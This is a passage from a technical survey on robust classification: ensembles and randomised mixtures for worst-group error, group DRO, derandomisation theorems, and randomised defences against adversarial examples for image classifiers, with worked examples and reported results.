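*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticises DORO's training procedure for lacking a convergence guarantee, and shows that its filter can fail even when estimating a mean from contaminated data. The paper also argues that DORO's assumptions about the loss can lead to weaker error rates than those of standard outlier-handling methods. These criticisms concern DORO's guarantees and do not contradict its experimental finding that outliers destabilise robust training.

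### From training data to new data

Theorem 5 bounds the error on the training examples, but a developer needs a low CVaR on new data, and Zhai and colleagues have no margin-based bound for that. Such bounds exist for ordinary boosting, and they show that a vote is likely to do well on new data if it gets most training examples right by a wide margin and its members come from a sufficiently simple class.

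With two labels, an expected loss of $L_i$ corresponds to a voting margin of $1 - 2L_i$, so a mixture with a low CVaR has large margins even on its worst examples. The existing bounds concern the average error of a vote, so they don't directly give a similar bound on a mixture's CVaR, which can multiply a small sampling error by up to 1/α. Large neural networks are also far from the simple classes these bounds require.

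If the networks fit every training example, the exponential update leaves the weights unchanged, and the primal program has no basis for choosing the probabilities. Any differences between the networks then come from chance in training, not from boosting directing them towards hard examples.

A developer can choose the probabilities on held-out data instead. For T networks and m held-out examples, a standard argument limits the sampling error in CVaR to the order of

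$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{m}}.$$

With 100 networks, 5,000 examples and α = 0.1, this is about 30 percentage points, ignoring constants. The actual error may well be much smaller, but the calculation shows why the developer should measure the final mixture on a third dataset that wasn't used to train the networks or set the probabilities.

### Do averaged networks help the worst-off?

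A developer may care more about a group with high error than about CVaR. Ko and colleagues tested whether deep ensembles help such groups without any robust training. They trained up to 50 copies of the same network and averaged their predictions. The copies differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the data and random changes to the images. They compared the ten classes on which a single network did best with the ten on which it did worst.

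| Dataset and network | Ten worst classes, single → 20 networks | Ten best classes, single → 20 networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 50.7% → 58.3% | 92.4% → 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 44.4% → 57.3% | 91.5% → 92.9% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet9 | 15.2% → 23.6% | 82.8% → 86.7% |
| TinyImageNet, ViT | 17.2% → 22.4% | 84.2% → 85.6% |

Across all twelve combinations of dataset and network, accuracy rose by 5 to 13 percentage points on the worst classes and by 1 to 4 on the best. Average accuracy stopped improving noticeably after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst classes kept rising as many more were added.

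Ko and colleagues attribute this pattern to disagreement among the networks, since averaging changes nothing if they all make the same prediction. Two ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 disagreed on 40% of images in the worst classes but only 8% in the best. Changing only the order of the training data created much of the disagreement.

I would put less weight on the word "fairness" than the paper does. The best classes had little room for improvement, and in nine of the twelve comparisons they lost a larger share of their errors than the worst classes. In the ResNet9 example, averaging removed 22% of the errors in the best classes and 10% in the worst. Some of the gain in the worst classes may also come from how the researchers selected them, because a class on which one network did unusually badly will tend to look better under any other network.

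The CelebA test avoids this selection problem because the group is fixed in advance. The networks had to distinguish blond from dark hair, and blond men made up about 1% of the data. Averaging 20 networks raised overall accuracy from 92.0% to 94.0%, and accuracy on blond men from 9.4% to 21.8%. The ensemble still misclassified almost four in five blond men, so most of its errors were shared by the individual networks, and averaging networks of the same kind does not remove shared errors.

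### When the advantaged group gains more

In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained 1,000 networks on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, and compared averages of ten networks with single ones on 15 tasks. Averaging improved overall performance on every task, but it often widened performance gaps between groups defined by age, gender or race, particularly where single networks already had large gaps.

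The clearest case was predicting age from faces, where averaging raised accuracy by about two percentage points but widened the gap between men and women in recall (the share of truly positive cases that a classifier identifies) by one to two points. Recall rose for men and stayed the same for women, while the false positive rate fell for both, but more for women. Neither type of error became more common for women, even though the gaps in recall and false positives both widened. In other tasks, such as predicting gender and comparing age groups, averaging slightly narrowed the recall gap.

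These results conflict with those of Ko and colleagues less than they first appear to. Ko and colleagues mainly measured accuracy on the worst classes, while Schweighofer and colleagues measured gaps between demographic groups, which can widen even when every group improves. Their explanations also agree, since both teams found larger gains where the networks disagreed more. Ko and colleagues saw the most disagreement in the worst classes, whereas in several tasks studied by Schweighofer and colleagues, the networks disagreed more on the group that was already ahead.

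Schweighofer and colleagues tested this explanation by controlling how much information each group's inputs contained. They trained networks to distinguish T-shirts from shirts. Each input was a stacked pair of pictures, identical for one group and different for the other. Different pictures gave the networks more ways to reach a prediction, so their predictions could vary more. Averaging the predictions raised overall accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4%, but the group with identical pictures gained almost nothing, and the gap in recall between the groups rose from 8.0 to 13.3 points.

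They also tried weighting the networks unequally, either choosing the best weights on validation data or basing them on each network's unfairness. On average, these ensembles fell between the equal-weight ensemble and the single networks, but results varied greatly between runs. α-AdaLPBoost chooses its probabilities for a different purpose but relies on a similar final step, so this result is a reason not to assume that well-chosen weights will carry over to new data. Setting a separate decision threshold for each group worked better. In the age task, it reduced the ensemble's gaps to those of single networks while keeping the gain in accuracy.

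### Conditions for a safe vote

Averaging might also make one group worse off, as a majority vote does when most members are wrong in the same region. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025), in *OxEnsemble*, derive a condition that rules this out for recall. Consider the positive examples in one group, and let L be the share of members that misclassify an example. The ensemble is "competent" on the group if, for every t from 0 up to 1/2,

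$$P\big(t \le L < \tfrac12\big) \;\ge\; P\big(\tfrac12 \le L \le 1-t\big).$$

If this condition holds for every group, the vote's recall in each group is at least the average recall of its members. In the earlier example of a harmful vote, two of three classifiers were wrong on 30% of the data and all three were right on the rest. At t = 0.1, the left side is 0 and the right side is 30%, so the condition fails.

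Rystrøm and colleagues build their ensemble from several prediction heads on one shared network. They train each head on a different part of the data and use the part it has not seen to enforce a fairness requirement, such as a minimum recall in every group. The heads then vote. If their errors are independent, a recall above 50% in every group is enough for competence. By the paper's formula, if the validation and test sets each contain 50 positive examples from a group, validation recall must reach about 66% to give 95% confidence that test recall exceeds 50%.

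The researchers stress that the exact figure of 50% depends on the heads making independent errors. Heads that share a network are unlikely to do so, but the experiments fit the theory reasonably well. Violations of the condition were common when recall was below 50% and levelled off above it. On three medical imaging datasets, the researchers report better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than existing methods. Their method needs group labels during training, so it does not solve the original problem of protecting unidentified groups.

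*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) does address unidentified groups. Its method first trains a network by ERM and keeps the network's internal features fixed. Each ensemble member then places one reference point, or prototype, per class among these features and classifies an input by its nearest prototype. A penalty discourages new members from placing their prototypes near earlier ones, and each member trains on a different class-balanced sample of held-out data. The ensemble averages the members' probabilities.

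Like boosting, the method of To and colleagues aims for later members of the ensemble to succeed where earlier ones fail. But it encourages different decision rules directly instead of raising the weight of misclassified examples, so it does not force members to concentrate on mislabelled examples. In tests on nine datasets, the ensemble's worst-group accuracy was often higher than that of the best previous methods.

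## Shifts between known groups

So far, the adversary could give every example its own weight. A developer often knows more about how the data may change. A new hospital may have more elderly patients, or a speech service may expand into a region with a different mix of accents, while the data within each group stay much the same. We model this by letting the adversary change only the groups' shares, so that all examples in a group gain or lose weight together. Even another deterministic classifier from the base class can then outperform the ERM classifier.

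### Three classifiers and two groups

Suppose group A makes up 60% of the data and group B 40%, and the base class has three classifiers.

| | Error in A | Error in B | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ (ERM) | 5% | 40% | 19% | 40% |
| h₂ | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| h₃ | 40% | 5% | 26% | 40% |
| Even mixture of h₁ and h₃ | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

ERM picks h₁ because its average error is one percentage point lower than that of h₂. If the adversary can put all the weight on one group, the worst-case error is the worst-group error, which is half as large for h₂ as for h₁.

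The proof that ERM is optimal fails here because the adversary can no longer reweight errors separately from correct predictions. To give more weight to the errors h₁ makes in group B, the adversary must also give more weight to the 60% of group B that h₁ gets right. On a single example, only a randomised classifier can have an expected loss between 0 and 1. But a deterministic classifier can have an error rate between 0 and 1 on a group, so it can balance its errors between groups without randomising.

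Randomising helps if the base class has no balanced classifier. Without h₂, both remaining classifiers have a worst-group error of 40%, and mixing them evenly lowers it to 22.5%. No other mixture of the two does better, because more of h₁ raises the error in B and more of h₃ raises the error in A. With h₂ available, no mixture has a lower worst-group error than h₂ alone, because if the adversary weights the groups equally, h₁ and h₃ each have an error of 22.5% and h₂ has an error of 20%.

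If the developer knows which group a person belongs to, using h₁ for group A and h₃ for group B gives an error of 5% in both. This rule is deterministic but lies outside the base class. It also needs group labels at prediction time, and the developer may have them only for the training data.

The assumption that the draw is hidden is also easier to accept for known groups, because the draw does not affect which group a person belongs to. The mixture must still draw separately for each person, since a single draw for everybody would leave one of the groups with an error of 40%.

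### Limiting the shift to groups

Hu and colleagues propose this kind of restriction as a remedy for their own negative result. Each example belongs to a category z. The categories' shares may change, but the distribution of inputs and labels within each category may not. The adversary's budget is an f-divergence between the old shares and the new ones. Write $\pi_z$ for the original share of category z and $p_z$ for the classifier's error in it. For a chi-squared ball that is not too large, the worst-case error is

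$$p + \sqrt{2\rho}\,\sqrt{\sum_z \pi_z\,(p_z - p)^2}.$$

Here the second term measures how much the error varies between groups, whereas it depended only on p when the adversary could reweight single examples. The standard deviation of the error between groups is 17.1 percentage points for h₁ and zero for h₂. At a radius of 0.5, the worst-case error is therefore 36.1% for h₁ and 20% for h₂.

h₂ has a lower error than h₁ once group B's share exceeds 42.9%, which requires a shift with a radius of only about 0.0017. If h₂ is unavailable, mixing h₁ with h₃ starts to help when the adversary can raise B's share above 50%, which requires a radius of about 0.021.

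In training, every example in a group gets the same weight factor. For a KL ball, this factor grows exponentially with the group's mean loss. For a small chi-squared ball, it grows linearly with the difference between the group's loss and the overall average. The factors add almost no computation to training.

The developer must supply the groups. Hu and colleagues suggest using class labels, subcategories of a class, or the time and place of data collection, because data from the same situation are likely to shift together. The choice matters because if every example forms its own group, every group's error is 0 or 1, and the ERM classifier is optimal again.

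Hu and colleagues tested group-robust training in the twelve comparisons described earlier, using a KL radius of 0.5 for both training and evaluation. The groups were classes in eight comparisons and subcategories in the other four. The subcategories were the original classes, which the researchers had merged into broader ones. The table shows results for six of the comparisons, averaged over 50 random splits of the data.

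| Dataset and type of group | Average error, ERM | Average error, group-robust | Worst case over groups, ERM | Worst case over groups, example-robust | Worst case over groups, group-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood, classes | 22.4% | 33.4% | 62.3% | 53.5% | 36.7% |
| Income, classes | 15.3% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Satellite images, classes | 25.2% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
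| Letters, classes | 14.3% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| Letters, subcategories | 17.5% | 34.2% | 52.1% | 60.1% | 43.0% |
| Newsgroups, subcategories | 19.0% | 23.3% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 31.1% |

Group-robust training had the lowest worst-group error in eleven of the twelve comparisons. In the other, the satellite-image task with classes as groups, it matched ERM. Training for robustness to reweighting of individual examples did worse than ERM in nine of the twelve, so the structure of the ambiguity set seems to have mattered more than the use of robust training itself.

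The trade-off between average and worst-case error varied widely. On the income data, average error rose by 3.4 points and worst-case error fell by 11.3 points. On the letter subcategories, average error nearly doubled and worst-case error fell by 9.1 points. The evaluation used the same groups and radius as the training, so these gains apply to the shifts the developer anticipated. A shift between other groups could produce a different ranking.

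Learning the best robust model may also take more data. For linear models, Hu and colleagues prove that the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$, where N is the number of examples, instead of the usual $N^{-1/2}$, so halving the distance takes 16 times as much data rather than four times. They note that a proof for a specific divergence might recover the usual rate.

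### Group DRO

Group DRO uses no budget and minimises the highest training loss among predefined groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) developed it for neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The method needs group labels for the training data, and developers often lack these labels.

The method reverses the roles in the Hedge algorithm, as boosting does, but puts the weights on groups instead of single examples. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues observe that this reversal is possible whenever the adversary has finitely many options. In each round, the learner finds the classifier with the lowest error under the current group weights. The algorithm then multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where ℓ is the group's loss and η is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

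Suppose the base class has only h₁ and h₃, the weights start at the groups' shares, and η = 1.

| Round | Weight on group B | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | h₁ |
| 2 | 48.6% | h₁ |
| 3 | 57.3% | h₃ |
| 4 | 48.6% | h₁ |
| 5 | 57.3% | h₃ |

The replies never stop alternating. After 100 rounds, the learner has used h₁ 51 times and h₃ 49 times. Drawing one of these replies at random gives a worst-group error of 22.9%, close to the optimum of 22.5%, but every reply, including the last, has a worst-group error of 40% on its own. Algorithms of this kind output random mixtures because their guarantee holds for the average over the rounds, not for any single round. If h₂ were available, the learner would pick it in round 2, and the weights would then stop changing because h₂ has the same error in both groups.

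For neural networks, finding the best reply in every round would mean training a new network each time. Group DRO instead takes one gradient step on the weighted loss, updates the weights and continues with the same network. Averaging the models from all steps would preserve the mixture's guarantee for a linear model with a convex loss, but not for a deep network or the 0-1 error, so the guarantee does not apply to the single network the developer ends up with.

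Group weights, like other forms of reweighting, can correct little once a large network fits all its training data. Sagawa and colleagues found that such networks had low worst-group accuracy because they generalised poorly on some groups. Combining Group DRO with an unusually strong L2 penalty or early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. The need for such a strong penalty agrees with the earlier theory of reweighting.

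### Learning from several distributions at once

Multi-distribution learning generalises the problem. The learner can sample from k unknown distributions and must find one classifier whose highest error across them is at most ε above that of the best classifier in the base class. The distributions need not be parts of one population, and the same input may have different labels under different distributions.

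In the realisable case, where some base classifier makes no errors on any of the k distributions, known algorithms return a deterministic classifier using about (d + k)/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension of the base class and ε is the error tolerance. In the agnostic case, the best rate is about (d + k)/ε². Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024) point out in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* that all earlier algorithms for this case output a mixture. A learner that must return a single member of the base class may need about dk/ε² examples. With d = 100 and k = 50, that is about 33 times the best agnostic rate, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

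Drawing one classifier from the mixture and using it for every prediction doesn't preserve the guarantee. By Markov's inequality, a single draw has at least an even chance of keeping its error on all k distributions below 2k times the mixture's worst expected error. With ten distributions and a worst expected error of 5%, that limit is 100%, so the bound is uninformative.

The bound is loose, but a single draw really can be that bad. Larsen and colleagues give an example with k inputs and k classifiers, in which each classifier errs on a different input and each distribution contains only one of the inputs. An equal mixture errs with probability 1/k on every distribution, while any single classifier errs all the time on one of them. (A majority vote would be right everywhere once k is at least three, so in this case the developer needs neither a lottery nor a lucky draw.)

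### When a deterministic rule can match any mixture

Randomness may be unnecessary when the list of distributions is finite. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951) proved this in *Elimination of Randomization in Certain Statistical Decision Procedures and Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* for atomless distributions, in which no single input has positive probability. For any randomised rule and any finite list of such distributions, some deterministic rule has exactly the same expected loss under every distribution on the list. The original theorem covered finite sets of decisions, such as the labels in classification. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2005) extended it in *On Dvoretzky–Wald–Wolfowitz theorem on nonrandomized statistical decisions* to very general sets of decisions and losses.

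To see why, suppose the developer uses h₁ on some region S of the inputs and h₃ everywhere else. If S is empty, the errors in groups A and B are 40% and 5%. If S contains every input, they are 5% and 40%, a change of −35 points in A and +35 in B. Lyapunov's theorem implies that, for atomless distributions, the pairs of changes that different choices of S can produce form a convex set. This set contains (0, 0) and (−35, +35), so it also contains their midpoint, (−17.5, +17.5). Some region S therefore gives an error of exactly 22.5% in both groups. *Relations Among Certain Ranges of Vector Measures* (1951), a companion paper by Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz, generalises Lyapunov's theorem.

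The region may look arbitrary. For example, if the inputs include a very precise measurement, the developer might use h₁ when the measurement's last digit is even and h₃ when it is odd. This works as long as the digit is unrelated to the classifiers' errors. The resulting rule is usually not in the base class, so the theorem is consistent with h₁ and h₃ each having a worst-group error of 40%.

The theorem does not cover free reweighting of single examples, because the list of distributions must be fixed before we choose the deterministic rule. Suppose h₁ and h₃ never err on the same example. The even mixture then has an expected loss of 1/2 on 45% of the data and 0 on the rest, so its CVaR at level 0.225 is 50%. The deterministic rule that matches the mixture's expected loss in both groups errs on 22.5% of the data. An adversary who sees the rule can put all the weight on those errors, so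 the rule's CVaR at the same level is 100%.

Dvoretzky and colleagues gave counterexamples showing that their theorem does not extend to infinitely many distributions without new restrictions. In *On a generalization of the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem*, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2017) extend it by requiring every set of inputs with positive probability to contain some variation that the adversary's weights cannot depend on. A deterministic rule can then use that variation in place of a coin flip. The condition holds if the population is atomless and the weights are constant within each group, even with infinitely many groups and all possible group shares. It fails if every example can have its own weight, because the weights can then depend on any variation that the rule might use.

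### Why derandomising can be hard

Real inputs are digital and some of them repeat, so their distributions have atoms, and the theorem no longer guarantees that a deterministic classifier can match a randomised one. Suppose there are three inputs, and each pair of them has two distributions, one that labels both inputs +1 and one that labels both −1. A deterministic classifier must give at least two of the three inputs the same label, so it is always wrong on at least one of the six distributions, whereas a classifier that picks each label by a fair coin flip is wrong half the time on every one.

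Larsen and colleagues use larger versions of this puzzle to prove that derandomising is computationally hard. They start from discrepancy minimisation, the problem of assigning a sign, +1 or −1, to each column of a table of zeros and ones so that, in every row, the signs of the columns with a 1 sum to nearly zero. Charikar and colleagues proved in 2011 that it is NP-hard to distinguish n × n tables where some choice of signs makes every row sum exactly zero from those where every choice leaves a row whose sum is at least a constant times √n in absolute value.

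The reduction makes each column an input and each row a pair of distributions. Both distributions are uniform over the inputs with a 1 in that row, but one labels them all +1 and the other labels them all −1. A deterministic classifier assigns a sign to each input, so it is also a choice of signs for the table. If a row has m ones and their signs sum to s, the classifier's errors on the two distributions are

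$$\frac12 + \frac{s}{2m} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac12 - \frac{s}{2m}.$$

If a perfect choice of signs exists, some classifier has an error of 50% on every distribution. Otherwise, every classifier's error exceeds 50% by at least a constant times 1/√n on some distribution. A learner that came close enough to the best achievable error would therefore solve the discrepancy problem.

Therefore, no efficient algorithm can always find a near-optimal deterministic classifier that is also quick to evaluate, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which most computer scientists doubt. The result holds even if ERM is easy and the learner knows all the distributions. It also rules out taking a majority vote of a few ERM classifiers as a general solution, although such votes work in the realisable case. In the basic construction, the best error is at least 50%,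 but adding an easy input that every distribution shares gives similar results for lower errors. A slow algorithm could still exist, and Larsen and colleagues leave open whether one could match the best sample size while using only ERM to search the base class.

### When the groups agree on the labels

The hard cases arise only when the same input has different label probabilities in different groups. Larsen and colleagues show that derandomising is efficient if the probability of each label, given the input, is the same in every distribution, even if the groups contain very different inputs. For example, two hospitals with different mixes of patients satisfy this condition if patients with identical records have the same chance of disease at both.

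Their method takes any mixture from an existing algorithm and assigns each input a fixed label in two steps.

1. Draw extra examples from each distribution. If an input occurs often enough for its more common label to be clear, always predict that label.
2. For every other input, draw one classifier from the mixture and keep its prediction permanently.

The first step deals with inputs that are both common in some group and strongly tilted towards one label, because one unlucky draw on such an input could noticeably raise that group's error. With ten groups, a target of ε = 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, an input that always has the same label qualifies if it makes up more than about 0.02% of some group. The remaining inputs are either rare or have labels so nearly balanced that both predictions have similar errors. Their separate draws largely cancel out, and Hoeffding's inequality keeps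 each group's error close to the mixture's.

The first step would fail if an input's label differed between groups, because the best label for a common input would then depend on the group. The method also assumes a finite set of possible inputs, which is true of any digital system. It needs about k/ε² extra examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. A hash function can replace the table of stored draws.

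### Later work on deterministic predictors

*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) extends this approach to very large collections of overlapping groups and sets a stricter goal. One predictor must do nearly as well on every group as the best classifier for that group. For groups A and B, that means an error close to 5% in both. The groups are defined by the inputs and belong to one population, so an input's labels follow the same distribution in every group that contains it.

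The algorithm needs about $(d_G + d_H)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $d_G$ and $d_H$ are the VC dimensions of the groups and the classifiers, and in general no learner can manage with substantially fewer. Its output is a mixture, but the developer can make it deterministic without significantly more data if the inputs have a computable order. The algorithm requires an ERM procedure that searches over pairs of groups and classifiers, and Okoroafor shows that this joint search can be NP-hard even when searching each class separately is easy.

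The guarantee is also weaker for small groups, because ε limits the excess error multiplied by the group's share. With ε = 1%, the error in a group with a 5% share can be 20 percentage points above the best possible for that group. Reducing that gap to one point would take about 400 times as much data. If each input belongs to only a few groups and the developer can list them, a different algorithm needs only about 20 times as much.

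*Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) gives a general method for removing randomness. It divides the inputs into cells of low probability and fixes one independent draw from the mixture in each. If no cell contains more than 0.01% of any group, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that the deterministic rule's error is within about two percentage points of the mixture's in all of 100 groups at once. For a million groups, the margin is only about three points. As with the 1951 theorem, the groups must be fixed before the draws.

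Training is still random after fixing the draws in this way, because a different set of draws would give a different classifier. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) removes this remaining randomness for predictors whose stated probabilities must match the observed frequencies in many groups. Its method lists a limited family of possible draws, tests the resulting predictors on held-out data and keeps the best one. The paper presents this as a proof that the randomness is unnecessary, and does not claim that the search is computationally efficient.

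## Adversaries that alter the inputs

The adversaries discussed so far could change how often each example occurs, but not the example itself. Someone trying to get a banned image past a filter instead alters the image's pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. Altered inputs that fool a classifier this way are called adversarial examples.

Suppose the adversary can move every input by a distance of at most ε but cannot change its label or its weight. The worst-case error of a classifier h is then

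$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{h(x')\ne y\}\Big].$$

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) describe an adversary that alters the inputs as shifting the whole data distribution while moving no point further than ε. The ambiguity set is therefore a Wasserstein ball of infinite order, because the infinite-order distance is the furthest that any probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. A ball of finite order limits an average of the distances, so the adversary can move a few inputs a long way if it leaves the rest where they are.

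### Fewest errors, highest worst case

Three equally weighted examples lie on a line, with a negative label at 0 and positive labels at 1 and 10. The base class contains the rules that predict positive above some threshold, and the adversary can move each input by up to 1.

| Threshold | Average error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ERM) | 0% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 9.5 | 33.3% | 66.7% |

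The ERM classifier gets all three examples right, but the adversary can push the inputs at 0 and 1 across its boundary. The same is true of every other threshold with no errors. A threshold of 5 misclassifies the input at 1 before the adversary alters anything, but the adversary can't move any other input across it. Its worst-case error is therefore half that of the ERM classifier, even though it makes more errors on the unaltered inputs.

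The thresholds of 5 and 9.5 make the same mistake on unaltered inputs, but their worst-case errors differ because an adversary can move the input at 10 past 9.5 but not past 5. No inflation map can therefore turn average error into worst-case error here, so the guarantee for ERM no longer holds. The usual alternative is adversarial training, which fits a network to inputs that an attack has altered.

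Randomising does not help here. The adversary can move the inputs at 0 and 1 to the same point, where any classifier's error probabilities for the two labels sum to at least 1. So no classifier, random or deterministic, can have a worst-case error below 33.3%.

### When one move cannot fool every member

A mixture can help if its members are vulnerable to different moves. Suppose an input at 0 has the label 1, and the adversary can again move it by up to 1. One classifier predicts 1 above −0.5, and another predicts 1 below 0.5. The adversary can fool the first by moving the input left and the second by moving it right, but no single move fools both. As before, the adversary must choose its move without seeing which classifier is drawn. An even mixture therefore has a worst-case error of 50%, compared with 100% for either classifier alone.

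Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, call this a matching penny configuration, after the game in which one player wins by guessing which side of a coin the other has chosen. For each example, they add up the probabilities of all the members that the adversary could fool separately, then subtract the largest total probability that it could fool with one move. The result is the matching penny gap. If the mixture draws classifier $h_t$ with probability $\lambda_t$, its worst-case error is

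$$\sum_t \lambda_t R(h_t) - \mathbb{E}[\text{gap}].$$

A mixture thus beats every classifier in its base class exactly when its expected gap exceeds the difference between its members' average worst-case error and the lowest worst-case error in the class. For a mixture of two different optimal classifiers, that difference is zero, so any positive gap is enough.

In one of the paper's examples, half the data sit at one point with label 1, and the rest are split equally among three points with label 0. No linear classifier has a worst-case error below 1/3, but an even mixture of two classifiers that each have a worst-case error of 1/3 lowers it to 1/4. The expected gap is therefore 1/12, so the two classifiers are in a matching penny configuration at one of the three points with label 0.

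The gain can be as large as 100 percentage points. Surround a single example with infinitely many linear boundaries, one in every direction, each just within the adversary's reach. The adversary can fool any one of these classifiers but no two with the same move, so a mixture spread evenly over all directions has a worst-case error of zero. (A classifier that gave every input the correct label of this one example would do equally well, but it is not in the base class.)

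At the other extreme, classifiers with parallel boundaries always have a gap of zero. In the example with three points on a line, moving a positive input as far left as possible fools every threshold rule that any move could fool, so a mixture of these rules can never do better than the best single rule.

### A disputed gain

Pinot and colleagues argued that a mixture can outperform any deterministic classifier. In their proof, they start with a classifier $h_1$, find the adversary's best attack on it, and train a second classifier $h_2$ as the best reply to that attack. Attacks that fool $h_1$ tend to fail against $h_2$, so choosing randomly between the two makes each attack less reliable.

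The proof requires an adversary that is penalised for its attacks. In one version, the adversary loses λ for each unit of probability it moves, where λ now denotes a penalty between 0 and 1. The theorem requires the probability of drawing $h_2$ to be below both λ and 1 − λ. An attack that fools only $h_2$ then gains less than the penalty, so the adversary does not make it. As λ falls to zero, the permitted probability of drawing $h_2$ also falls to zero, so this theorem gives no advantage against an adversary that faces no penalty. It also covers only two labels and deterministic attacks.

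Pinot and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained one network adversarially and a second on images altered to fool the first, then chose between them at random, using the second with probability 20%. Robust accuracy is the share of images classified correctly under attack, averaged over the random choice of network.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
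|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 88% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 83% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixture | 80% | 55% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary training | 62% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 58% | 26% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixture | 56% | 40% |

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because a weak attack misses changes to the input that would have fooled the classifier.

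*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the evaluation had been too lenient. The evaluation averaged the members' surrogate losses over the random draw and looked for a change to the input that raised this average. For linear classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that this can amount to attacking a compromise classifier that is not in the mixture, and the resulting change may fool none of the members. They replaced it with an evaluation that considers the members individually and measures the total probability of those that each change fools.

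The researchers trained new mixtures by the same method and evaluated them both ways. The table gives robust accuracy for one set of tests, in which the adversary was allowed a smaller change to ImageNet inputs than to inputs from the other datasets.

| Dataset | Single adversarially trained network | Mixture, earlier evaluation | Mixture, new evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
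| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Under the new evaluation, the mixture's apparent gain of about 15 points over the single network on CIFAR-10 became a loss of 5. The pattern held for five network architectures and two ways of measuring distance, and the mixture was worse every time. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probability of using each network, accuracy was highest when the system always used the first.

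### What a mixture can achieve

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, then worked out when a mixture can help at all. For two classifiers with worst-case errors $R_1$ and $R_2$, let m be the share of examples on which the adversary can fool either one, but not both with the same move. Randomising helps exactly when

$$m > |R_1 - R_2|.$$

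When $m > |R_1 - R_2|$, the best choice is an even draw, which has a worst-case error of $(R_1 + R_2 - m)/2$. Otherwise, the better classifier alone is at least as good as any mixture. This is the matching penny condition for two members, since an even draw has an expected gap of $m/2$ and its members' average error exceeds the lower one by $|R_1 - R_2|/2$.

In the earlier evaluation, drawing the first network about 90% of the time had worked best. That result should have aroused suspicion, because the theorem shows that an uneven draw can never be the only optimum. Dbouk and Shanbhag also report that the adversary could fool the second network on every example. A 90/10 mixture can then be right at most 90% of the time on the 45.7% of CIFAR-10 images where the first network withstands attack, and at most 10% of the time on the others. Its robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed about 46.5%,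 so the reported 61.1% was impossible.

For a larger mixture, sort the members' worst-case errors from lowest to highest as $R_1 \le \dots \le R_M$. Whatever the probabilities, the mixture's worst-case error lies between

$$\min_k \frac{R_k}{k} \quad\text{and}\quad R_M.$$

A mixture of three classifiers, each with a worst-case error of 60%, can thus have a worst-case error anywhere from 20% to 60%. It can reach 20% only if the adversary cannot fool any two of them together, which is hard to achieve because changes that fool one network often fool others. The upper limit of 60% is an advantage over averaging the networks' scores, which can produce a classifier worse than every member.

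Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design a better training method. It trains each new network on images altered to fool the current mixture, including the new network, so that no member becomes easy to fool. On CIFAR-10, mixtures of four networks had robust accuracy 3 to 4.5 points higher than a single network for each of three architectures. For ResNet-20, robust accuracy rose from 42.0% to 46.4% and accuracy on unaltered images from 73.2% to 76.0%.

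A deterministic ensemble of four networks, trained by another method, came within 0.1 points of the randomised classifier's robust accuracy for all three architectures. The advantage of the random draw in these tests is therefore that it takes less computation, because each prediction runs one network instead of four.

### Two labels: replacing the draw with a threshold

With two labels, a deterministic classifier can always match a mixture's worst-case error if it may come from outside the base class. Let g(x) be the probability that the mixture gives input x the label 1. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, define a deterministic rule that predicts 1 when g(x) > t. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the worst-case error of these rules, averaged over all thresholds, is no higher than the mixture's, so at least one rule does as well as the mixture.

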